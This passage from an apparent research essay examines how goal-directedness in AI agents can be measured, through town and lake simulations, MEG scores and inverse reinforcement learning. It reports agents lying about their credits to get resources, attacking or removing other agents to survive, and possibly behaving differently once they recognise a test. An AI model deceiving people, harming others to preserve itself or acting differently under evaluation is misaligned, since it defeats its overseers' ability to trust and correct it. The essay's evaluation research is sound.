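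### Fifteen days in a simulated town

The most elaborate of these simulations comes from the company Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a town with over 40 locations, more than 120 tools, real weather and news, and a town hall where the agents could vote on laws. They ran five such towns for 15 days each. In four of them, a single model controlled all the agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models.

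The towns started with the same roles and rules but turned out very differently. The ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents all survived, committed no crimes and cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents fought and set fire to buildings, and were all dead within four days. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents survived, but they kept committing crimes until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, cast no votes and all died. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

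Akkil and colleagues were most interested in how agents' behaviour changed with the agents around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate for Claude agents rose slightly in the mixed town, from zero to 0.04%. The researchers conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it. If they're right, this would be the real counterpart of the table for mouse A. But the comparison is between ten Grok agents that filled every role between them and three that had particular roles, and the figures come from one run of each town. Repeated runs had similar outcomes overall, but the exact numbers varied.

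The town provides little evidence about goals that nobody assigned, because its designers gave every role a "north star" to aim for. For example, the resource strategist's prompt set the aim of creating an economy in which doing nothing is expensive, and suggested using resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". In the mixed town, the resource strategist was a Gemini agent. It and one other Gemini agent committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes. All the agents also learned from their prompts that they would die without energy, which they had to buy with credits.

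The best candidate for unassigned behaviour is a form of fraud. In the otherwise law-abiding Claude town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none, although the town's records showed that it had some. Nobody had told the agents to lie, but lying served a goal the prompt had given them, so it is better evidence of how these agents pursue a goal than of where their goals come from.

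### One sentence that changes the vote

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, returned to the lake simulation with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a month to survive. Agents can write laws as short programs, which take effect if a majority approves. When fish were plentiful, laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields 28 units a month and five agents need 35, so they cannot all survive unless the group has savings. Laws made almost no difference in this version (2.5% against 0%).

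The agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but usually voted them down. To find out why, Rehm took one such law and one state of the lake, and recorded how the models voted with and without a short note in the prompt. Under the worst scarcity, they accepted their own removal in 34% of votes without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about acting in their own interest. He concludes that there is almost no stable disposition to discover.

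He also found that the models were somewhat sensitive to norms. A note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. A note that the removed agent would die lowered it by only 10 points. In another test, a law that would immediately remove an agent named on the ballot passed 8.3% of the time, while a law that would lead to a removal later and named nobody on the ballot passed 54.7% of the time. The models evidently understood the second kind of law, because two thirds of their written reasons mentioned the removal.

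These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to find an agent's goal by watching it in a simulation. If Rehm had run only one version of the prompt, he could have concluded that the models were devoted to the community or to themselves, depending on which version he chose. A supporter of simulation can reply that this makes it more important to run many versions, since a single score would have hidden the instability.

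But the clearest findings came from controlled votes, in which Rehm changed one sentence and kept everything else the same. The free-running simulations were harder to interpret. For example, no one starved in any of the seven runs where the agents removed somebody in the first three rounds, compared with one of the six where they waited until at least the seventh round. Rehm can't tell whether early removal saved those groups or whether groups that were already doing well were quicker to act. Causal intervention may be the most useful of the features that Rajcic and Søgaard want to observe, provided that the researcher is the one who intervenes.

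### The choices inside a simulator

A simulator is also a model that somebody chose. Piatti and colleagues decided how fast fish breed, what the agents know and when they may speak. Their three scenarios use the same mathematics, yet groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents survived every run as fishermen and none as shepherds. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goal-directedness scores are not objective because they depend on a model, the same must apply to what researchers observe in a simulation.

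Rajcic and Søgaard don't claim otherwise, and people who build simulators can state their assumptions as openly as anyone else. A designer has to choose a setting but doesn't have to choose a utility function, and she can change the setting to check whether a pattern persists. This defence is reasonable, but it applies only to patterns that do persist, and the contrast between fishermen and shepherds suggests that some won't.

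It's harder to do without a goal when describing what an agent did. An agent can only persist towards some outcome, so anyone who calls it persistent has to say which outcome. An agent that catches ten tons every month might be persisting in protecting the lake, in earning a steady income or in copying its last answer. Akkil and colleagues had to decide whether 11 further cases in the Claude town counted as deception, because the agents had spread false claims as part of a declared experiment. They excluded these cases as a matter of definition. In the mixed town, a language model flagged 28 deceptions, but the researchers could confirm only 12 against the town's records.

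Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how much an observer can infer from simulated agents' behaviour. They assigned each agent one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, so the right answers were known. Classifiers that saw only the agents' behaviour and surroundings identified the motive 98% to 100% of the time and the outlook 34% of the time (guessing would get 11%). The classifiers did worse when a different language model played the agents.

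Observers can recognise motives very reliably if they have a short list of candidates and thousands of examples from the same model. But no such list exists for goals that nobody assigned. A researcher could instead disturb a simulated group in many ways and record which conditions the agents restore. She would still have to choose what to record, but wouldn't need to decide in advance which condition was the goal.

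### From the simulated lake to the world

Behaviour in a simulated lake may not carry over to a company's computer network. Rajcic and Søgaard call this problem *link uncertainty*, a term from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. They use it for doubts about how closely a simulation matches real situations and how easily people could prevent the harm it suggests. They raise these doubts about studies that look for signs of unintended goals in agents' written reasoning. They argue that it's unclear how likely such behaviour is in practice, and that the annotators can only imagine its effects on users.

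The complaint applies at least as strongly to the simulation of five fishermen and a lake. Rajcic and Søgaard propose making simulations more realistic, but the realism has to be in features that affect how agents behave. The simulated town had live weather from New York, which probably affects an agent's conduct less than a prompt that lists punching among the ways to gain influence. Developers could get closer to realistic conditions by running agents in a copy of the system where the agents will work, with the same tools and instructions, and later comparing the simulation with records of actual use. None of the simulations described here included such a comparison.

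Even an accurate simulation goes out of date, which Rajcic and Søgaard accept as a convincing argument against their own proposal. People keep finding new uses for AI agents, so a simulation meant to stay relevant would have to anticipate uses that don't exist yet. The agents change too, and most of the models in GovSim's table are now several generations old. Researchers could repeat the simulation with each new model and each new use. This would be easier if short runs were informative, and they may be, since Akkil and colleagues report that their towns had begun to diverge within the first week. Scores from tests of a single agent also go out of date as models and settings change.

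### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also behave differently because it has worked out that the lake isn't real. Masumori and Ikegami found a related effect when they added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o attacked its starving neighbour in 83.3% of trials without the sentence and 16.7% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way.

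The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the attacks became rare when the model was told it was only playing a game. The same result is a warning for anyone who relies on simulations, because a model may behave differently at work than in what it takes for a game. The result is weak evidence for either conclusion. If there were six trials in each condition, the attacks fell from five to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers also didn't measure whether any model had suspected it was in a game without being told.

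A researcher can check for this by running the same scenario with and without such a sentence. If the behaviour changes, the simulation is not a reliable guide to real use. If the behaviour stays the same, the simulation may still be a poor guide, because the model may have recognised it as a simulation both times.

A trainee in a flight simulator knows that nobody can die, but the instructor can still learn from the session because the trainee wants to show how well he flies. The comparison with pilots fails for an AI agent that behaves well only to protect a hidden goal, because the agent has no similar wish to show what it can do.

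## How far the score moves when the modeller chooses differently

A score comes from a formula, so anyone can change one modelling choice, keep the behaviour fixed and calculate the difference. Finding out which choices matter in a simulation can take many runs. MacDermott and colleagues warn that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends heavily on which variables a researcher measures, and perhaps also on whether she gives a variable two possible values or many. They give few worked examples, so the calculations below about mice and stones apply their formula to new cases. Only the scores of 0.19 for the 0.8 mouse and 0.69 for the perfect mouse come from their paper.

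### The same mouse with another target

The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese, because it succeeds no more often than a mouse that tosses a coin. Now let the utility be +1 for ending up on the left-hand square and −1 for ending up on the right-hand one. Going left is the only optimal move, so the best predictor gives it a probability of 1:

$$\text{MEG}_{\text{left}} = \ln 1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69.$$

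The mouse's score has gone from the lowest possible to the highest, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A researcher who had only thought of cheese would have found no goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal involving other variables.

The high score also deserves some suspicion. MEG excludes a system's own actions from the target to rule out trivial goals. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. But on a grid where every move succeeds, the mouse's final square corresponds exactly to its move, so excluding actions doesn't help much if the modeller picks that square as the target.

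### Counting the options

The 0.8 mouse scores 0.19 when the modeller gives it two options, towards the cheese and away from it. Suppose she notices that the mouse can set off towards the cheese with its left foot or its right foot, and lists these as separate options. A uniform guess now gives each of three options a probability of one third. The best predictor still has to reach the cheese 80% of the time, so

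$$\frac{2e^{\beta}}{2e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} = 0.8, \qquad e^{2\beta} = 2,$$

and it gives the options probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.4 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -0.73 - 0.32 + 1.10 \approx 0.04.$$

This holds even if the mouse always starts with its left foot, because wanting cheese gives the predictor no reason to favour either foot.

If she splits "away" instead, the condition becomes

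$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 2e^{-\beta}} = 0.8, \qquad e^{2\beta} = 8,$$

and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The score rises to

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -0.18 - 0.46 + 1.10 = 0.46.$$

In general, all that matters is the share $b$ of the listed options that lead to the cheese:

$$\text{MEG} = 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{b} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{1-b}.$$

| Options towards | Options away | Share towards ($b$) | Score of the 0.8 mouse |
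|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.04 |

In the last row, random choice would get the cheese 90% of the time, so the mouse does worse than chance. The version of MEG that turns negative below chance would give it −0.04. The same behaviour can therefore make the mouse seem to want cheese or to avoid it, depending on how finely the modeller divides its moves.

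Economists know this as the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses another colour shouldn't make people more likely to travel by bus. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a version for language models. A model chooses among 11 equally good answers, of which ten are paraphrases of one another and one is different. The usual formula for noisy choice, which MEG also uses for a single decision, gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. If a model instead gives the different answer half the time, its MEG score for the goal of giving that answer is 0 when the modeller lists the paraphrases as one option and 0.55 when the modeller lists them as ten.

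People don't choose as though duplicates were separate options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked online participants to pick a route round an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same left-hand route and three similar ones on the right. The usual formula predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. That result came from only 37 people, but it differed significantly from the prediction.

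The modeller can fix the mouse example in two ways. She can treat the choice of foot as a second decision, which the mouse makes whichever way it goes. Or she can use *nested logit*, a method from 1978 that groups similar options and divides the probability among the groups first. If she gives "towards" and "away" equal weight as groups, the score stays at 0.19 however many feet the mouse has. But she still has to decide which options are similar. Bobu and colleagues calculate similarity from features of each route, but somebody has to choose those features. Pitis suggests a check based on behaviour instead, in which the modeller adds or removes other options and sees whether the ratio between the probabilities of two options changes. If it does, the ungrouped formula is unsuitable.

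### An agent that may change its mind

In Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, the modeller also has to decide what an agent is allowed to do. On one path, the triangle seems to head for a balloon, then turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device family and two kinds of agent predicted this path very differently (lower is better):

| Model of the triangle | Negative log likelihood (nats) |
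|---|---|
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent that may not switch goals | 92.1 |

An observer starts with even odds on whether the triangle is an agent or a device. If she assumes that agents never change their goals, she would conclude that the odds are about a trillion to one that it's a device. If she assumes that agents can switch goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it's an agent.

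Allowing the triangle to change goals carries a fairly small penalty. The model assigns probability $1/(t+1)$ to a change of goal at step $t$. If the triangle never changes its goal, allowing for the possibility lowers the agent family's log-likelihood by at most $\ln(t+1)$ nats, or 4.6 after 100 steps. An actual switch between four goals at step 20 lowers it by about $\ln 21 + \ln 4 \approx 4.4$ nats. An observer who explains aimless wandering as a long series of goal changes therefore incurs a penalty for each change.

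Changing the kind of agent reverses the result, but the observer can use the triangle's moves to choose between the two kinds. Both make predictions about the same moves, and the kind that can switch does better by almost 62 nats. If she were unsure beforehand, she could give each kind half the weight. She would then lose at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats relative to picking the better kind, and the triangle would still count as an agent. Watching the mouse doesn't settle how to count its options in this way, because the uniform guess is only a baseline and nobody expects it to be right.

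### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard use three variations on the mouse example to argue that behavioural definitions give strange results:

- The mouse walks around a grid that contains no cheese.
- A stone that can't move takes the mouse's place.
- A black hole takes the cheese's place, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

They argue that in each case random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. They are criticising MacDermott and colleagues' definition in words, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising a utility function predicts its behaviour well. If every policy in the empty grid is optimal, then whatever the mouse does is consistent with optimising for cheese. Under the definition, every agent would then be goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

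The formula doesn't give this result. In all three cases every policy has the same expected utility, as it did for the mouse that responded to the rain, so the score is 0 whatever the system does. Behaviour can be consistent with a hypothesis without being well predicted by it, and the formula measures only prediction. The three cases therefore show that the definition in words is loose, but they are only a weak objection to the measure.

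Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate part of this. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues' proof about utilities beyond a system's influence may already cover the stone, but they are less sure about the black hole, where the answer "depends on how we formalize things". The proof assumes that no path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility. A modeller could reasonably draw such a path for the mouse, because its moves lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. The theorem would then not apply as stated, but the score would still be 0, since the calculation only requires the utilities to be equal. If the modeller instead makes the utility depend on which side the mouse falls in from, a mouse that always falls in from the left scores 0.69 for that goal.

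The stone supports their point better than they suggest. If it has a single option, its score is $\ln 1 - \ln 1 = 0$. If the modeller lists "left", "right" and "stay" but none of them moves the stone, the score is still 0. But suppose she models the stone as though it could have moved. One option would get the cheese, and the other two would miss it. The stone always stays put, so the best predictor is a policy that avoids cheese and splits its probability between the two ways of missing it:

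$$\ln \tfrac{1}{2} - \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.41.$$

The signed version gives a score of −0.41, so the stone appears to dislike cheese. For the goal of staying where it is, the stone gets the maximum score, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The model is wrong about the stone, but nothing in the formula would show this.

People can easily credit an agent with options it doesn't know it has. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations on four grids, the paper tested robots that were wrong about which routes a human could have demonstrated. The median loss was zero for every type of error, since the robot often ended up with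 an equally good plan. The largest losses came when the robot wrongly assumed that the best route was open to the human and also left out some routes that were open. In the most extreme cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the true goal. A researcher could make the same mistake by including a tool that an AI agent doesn't know about in the list of its options.

Rajcic and Søgaard also reply that 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, and the score can't show that the mouse isn't looking for it. They're right that this zero means something different from the zero of a mouse that wanders at random in a grid with cheese, where it could have scored 0.69. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness makes the difference explicit. In the empty grid, actual, random and best possible performance are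 all equal, so its formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

### Cheese, this cheese or cheese now

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. They describe a goal as a list of propositions and ask how a test could distinguish one list from the same list with one more item. For example, a tennis player might want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin.

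In the original grid, no calculation can distinguish the goals "cheese", "this cheese" and "cheese now". There is one piece of cheese and one move, so each outcome has the same utility under all three goals, and the 0.8 mouse scores 0.19 for each. The researcher needs a situation in which the goals assign different utilities. Suppose a mouse can go to piece A, to piece B or to an empty corner. One mouse goes to A and B equally often, and another always goes to A.

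| Mouse | Score for any cheese | Score for piece A only |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A or B equally often | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Always takes A | 0.41 | 1.10 |

For the goal of getting any cheese, the best predictor divides its probability equally between A and B, so both mice score $\ln 3 - \ln 2 \approx 0.41$. The narrower goal of getting only piece A distinguishes them. Each run of the second mouse favours this goal over "any cheese" by 0.69 nats, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1 after ten runs.

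So MEG can distinguish goals of different granularity once a researcher has written them down and built a situation where they differ, but she can't do this for every possible distinction. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider cream cheese, the proteins in the cheese and the legal right to own it as possible goals, and argue that precise definitions of goals are highly impractical outside toy examples.

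When the goal is unknown, the score also favours more detailed descriptions of it. By MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about means and ends, replacing the target variable with a more detailed version can never lower the score. A researcher who simply chose the highest-scoring description would tend towards ever narrower goals, and eventually towards one that records every move. To avoid this, she has to limit how detailed the goal can be or penalise detail.

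The modeller's choices also affect scores for language-model agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent choosing between two equally short routes often took the one with a useless key on it. This preference would affect a score for arriving with the key, but not a score for reaching the target square, because both routes are equally good for that goal. Even when the goal is only to reach the target, the result depends on what the researcher counts. With the key present, slightly more of the agent's moves were optimal (76.0% against 74.3%), but it reached the target slightly less often (71.4% against 75.5%). Both differences may be due to chance.

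### Choices that leave the score alone

Many of the modeller's choices that look arbitrary don't affect MEG. If the modeller doubles the utilities, the 0.8 mouse's rationality parameter $\beta$ falls from 0.69 to 0.35 and its score stays the same. Pitis notes that an agent's choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, so a value of $\beta$ means nothing without the scale. Splitting every option into the same number of equivalent ones also leaves the score unchanged, because the share of options that lead to the cheese stays the same.

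For tasks with many steps, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which changes to the rewards leave maximum entropy policies as they were. One of them is *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

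Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. The mouse gets an extra reward for entering a square and loses it on leaving, so over a whole run the extra rewards cancel except at the ends. Another harmless change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. On ice where a move to the right succeeds three times in four, giving the mouse a reward of 1 for every attempt is equivalent to giving it 4/3 for each success.

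Changing the discount factor can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose a mouse can have a small piece of cheese worth 2 now or a large one worth 3 two steps later, and it always waits. If the modeller assumes $\gamma = 0.9$, the large piece is worth $0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$ and waiting is best. If she assumes 0.8, it is worth 1.92 and waiting is a mistake. The signed score changes from +0.69 to −0.69, but the unsigned score is 0.69 both times and so doesn't show the change. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of the environment, can lead to a badly wrong inference about the goal.

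The score also depends on the length of a step. A mouse that uses all five of its moves to walk five squares to the cheese scores 0.69 if the modeller treats the walk as a single choice of direction, and $5 \ln 2 \approx 3.47$ if she treats each step as a separate choice.

### What to report with a score

Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to state their modelling assumptions, and the calculations suggest which ones a reader would need:

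- **The goal:** the utility function or the class of functions tried, how finely it distinguishes outcomes, and any discount factor.
- **The options:** the full list, the length of a step, the reason for treating each option as one, and evidence that the system could have taken it.
- **The rivals:** whether the goal had to outperform random choice or a family of mechanical rules, what mistakes and changes of goal an agent could make, and how likely each hypothesis was beforehand.
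- **The situations:** where the researcher observed the system, and what she assumed about the effects of its actions.
- **The range:** the lowest and highest scores that any behaviour could have got for this goal, and whether doing worse than chance counts as negative.

She should also recalculate the score with other reasonable choices. For the 0.8 mouse, reporting that the score lies between 0.04 and 0.46 when one option is split would be more informative than reporting 0.19 to more decimal places.

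For a single decision like this one, the signed version gives a higher score to the mouse that gets the cheese more often, whatever the list of options, provided that the modeller uses the same list for both mice. Suppose the first mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time and a second goes 60% of the time. The first scores 0.19 and the second 0.02 when there are two options, 0.04 and −0.01 when "towards" is split, and 0.46 and 0.15 when "away" is split. The unsigned version can reverse the order. With four options towards the cheese and one away, the first mouse scores 0 and the second scores 0.10.

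## Whether behaviour or internals can identify one goal

A researcher who reports all her modelling choices may still have scored the agent against the wrong goal, because another goal might fit the same behaviour just as well. Inverse reinforcement learning faces this problem when it looks for a reward function that would make an agent's behaviour in a known environment optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and listed "degeneracy", the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as a key issue.

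### Many rewards for the same moves

Suppose a mouse lives on three squares in a row. At each step it moves one square left or right, and if it moves towards the wall at either end it stays where it is. It gets a reward of $r_L$, $r_M$ or $r_R$ for each step it spends on the left, middle or right square, and the discount factor is 0.9. The mouse always heads right and then stays at the right-hand end. This is optimal whenever

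$$r_R \geq r_M \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9\,r_R + 0.1\,r_M \geq r_L.$$

Very different rewards meet both conditions:

| Left | Middle | Right | What the mouse would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Only the right-hand square |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | Either end, with a slight preference for the right |
| 0 | −5 | 1 | The right-hand square, and to avoid the middle |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Ng and Russell proved the general version. List the rewards of all the states in a vector $R$. Then a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

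$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For each state, the left-hand side compares following the policy with taking action $a$ once and then following the policy. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero too, so this reward fits any behaviour.

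The zero reward is a problem only if we assume the mouse is perfectly rational. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that constant rewards do not explain every behaviour in maximum entropy models. In those models an indifferent mouse moves at random, so a mouse that reliably heads right must care about something. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out which rewards remain consistent with behaviour under such a model in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then fixes the rewards up to potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out along a route.

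Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. The ambiguity does no harm if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same answer to her question.

For example, on ice where moves succeed three times in four, a reward of 1 for every attempt is equivalent to a reward of 4/3 for every success. If the ice gets worse and moves succeed only one time in four, an attempt is still worth 1 under the first reward but only 1/3 on average under the second. If offered an alternative worth 0.5, a mouse with the first reward would keep trying and a mouse with the second would give up. Data from the old ice fit both rewards equally well, so they can predict behaviour there but not on the new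 ice.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a range of possible objectives for a language model, rather than a single one, and narrows the range over several rounds of evidence. The inferred reward can be useful even if some ambiguity remains. Training with it reduced toxic output about as much as training with the true reward.

### What chosen experiments add

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an agent's behaviour can fit more than one reward function. Some reward functions differ only by a constant or in their units, as prices in dollars and cents do. No experiment can tell these apart, and there is no need to. Others lead to the same behaviour in one environment but can be told apart by observing the agent in a different one.

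In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may want only $x$, or it may also like a square $y$ that lies on the way. The experimenter moves the walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4. If the agent now goes to $y$, it must value $y$ too, and the distances give some idea of how much.

If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, she can find the whole reward function quickly. She first offers the agent choices between many pairs of squares at once, which halves the candidates for the best square in each experiment. She finds the worst square in the same way. For every other square, she offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability $\alpha$ and the best with probability $1-\alpha$. She adjusts $\alpha$ to find the point where the agent switches. If the best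 square is worth 1 and the worst 0, the square being tested is worth $1-\alpha$ at that point. She can test all the squares at once, so a grid of 100 squares needs about 7 experiments for each of the three stages, or 21 in total, to find every reward to within 0.01.

This goes further than the causal test of agency, which only detects whether an agent adapts. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, that its reward depends only on the state and never changes, and that the experimenter can see its complete policy. They think it unrealistic for an experimenter to rearrange the environment at will, so they also study one who can only move walls. She picks each maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, but several may still fit the agent's behaviour in every maze she can build.

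An agent could also behave differently because somebody is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results of this kind usually assume the agent's policy does not depend on how the researcher collects the data. Without that assumption, more experiments may only show more of how the agent behaves when it is tested.

### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. They model an agent as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

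Imagine a mouse that goes to the cheese in the dark and walks away from it under a bright light. At least four pairs explain this:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cheese is good | Picks the best move in the dark and the worst in the light |
| Cheese is bad | Picks the worst move in the dark and the best in the light |
| Cheese is good in the dark and bad in the light | Always picks the best move |
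| Nothing is good or bad | Follows the rule "towards cheese in the dark, away in the light" |

Somebody who wanted to help the mouse would need to know which pair was right. She should switch off the light if cheese is good for the mouse and light makes it panic, but she can leave the mouse alone if lit cheese is bad for it. Watching the mouse in more environments won't show which pair is right, because a planner can contain a different bias for each environment.

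Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair yields the policy once the planner is applied to the reward, which takes one short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A planner that ignores rewards and just follows the policy is about as simple as the policy, and so is a reward for doing exactly what the policy does. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to reject either of these empty explanations. It also can't distinguish a love of cheese from a hatred of it, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs to the program.

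These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair for a human is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. For the mouse, the sensible explanations are also short, so simplicity would neither favour them nor count against them.

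People often agree about one another's goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions that nobody could learn from observation alone. For example, an observer might assume that a mouse usually chooses well in conditions it is used to. If mice are used to the dark, this assumption rules out the possibility that the mouse hates cheese, but not that it dislikes cheese only when the cheese is lit.

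All four explanations predict the mouse's present behaviour equally well, so someone interested only in that behaviour can ignore the problem. Their predictions differ if the mouse becomes more competent. Suppose further training teaches it to pick the best move every time. The mouse for which cheese is good would then go to the cheese even in the light, and the one for which cheese is bad would never go to it. This ambiguity matters to AI developers because they keep making their systems more competent.

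In practice, this ambiguity is greater for some behaviours than others, which may be why Starace and Soule's classifiers recognised agents' motives much better than their moral outlooks. An agent that gathers resources probably wants wealth, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return or be building a coalition.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Someone who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because they don't know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far the agent's past behaviour can narrow down what it will do there.

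One example in the paper is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible recover. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects recovery and blood pressure in its training environment, a condition called *grounding*. In that environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy, and an observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose.

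Treatment 1 may be the wrong answer, although it looks like the obvious one. The patients who already had healthy blood pressure may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness, and treatment 1 may work for them because of those differences. The observer has no evidence of what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that all of these patients would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1.

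Let $\Delta$ be the AI's expected recovery rate with treatment 1 minus its expected rate with treatment 0. Write $z$ for healthy blood pressure, $Y=1$ for recovery, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the probabilities observed under each treatment. Then

$$\Delta \geq P_1(Y=1, z) - \big[P_0(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_0(z)\big] = 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4.$$

The opposite extreme gives $\Delta \leq 0.8$. Since $\Delta$ could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. No other analysis of the same data could tighten these bounds, because Bellot and colleagues prove that each bound is the value of $\Delta$ under some internal model consistent with all the data.

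If 90% of patients had already had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the lower bound would be $0.9 - (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35$. Because this is positive, the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. The bound becomes positive once the share passes two thirds. So past behaviour is a good predictor of behaviour in a new environment if the new conditions were already common in the old one. Evidence from several environments can tighten the bounds further. But if the observer knows that blood pressure will change but not how, no behaviour can rule out any decision.

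The calculation also assumes that the AI is trying to help patients recover. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues a stand-in for recovery instead. If at least 90% of the recoveries count as successes by the AI's standard, their lower bound for $\Delta$ falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to recovery, she can't rule anything out. The coin agent posed the same difficulty, since its behaviour in training was consistent with seeking either the coin or the coin's usual place.

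### Reading a task from a network's weights

An observer who could read an agent's goals and beliefs from its internals would have less need of such bounds. Rajcic and Søgaard offer an experiment as evidence that the internals contain no goals to read. They used up to 1,000 small linear networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two bell-shaped clusters of points, but the clusters' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. A probe could not identify from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the type of probe may explain this result, but doubt it because linear and nonlinear probes both performed at chance.

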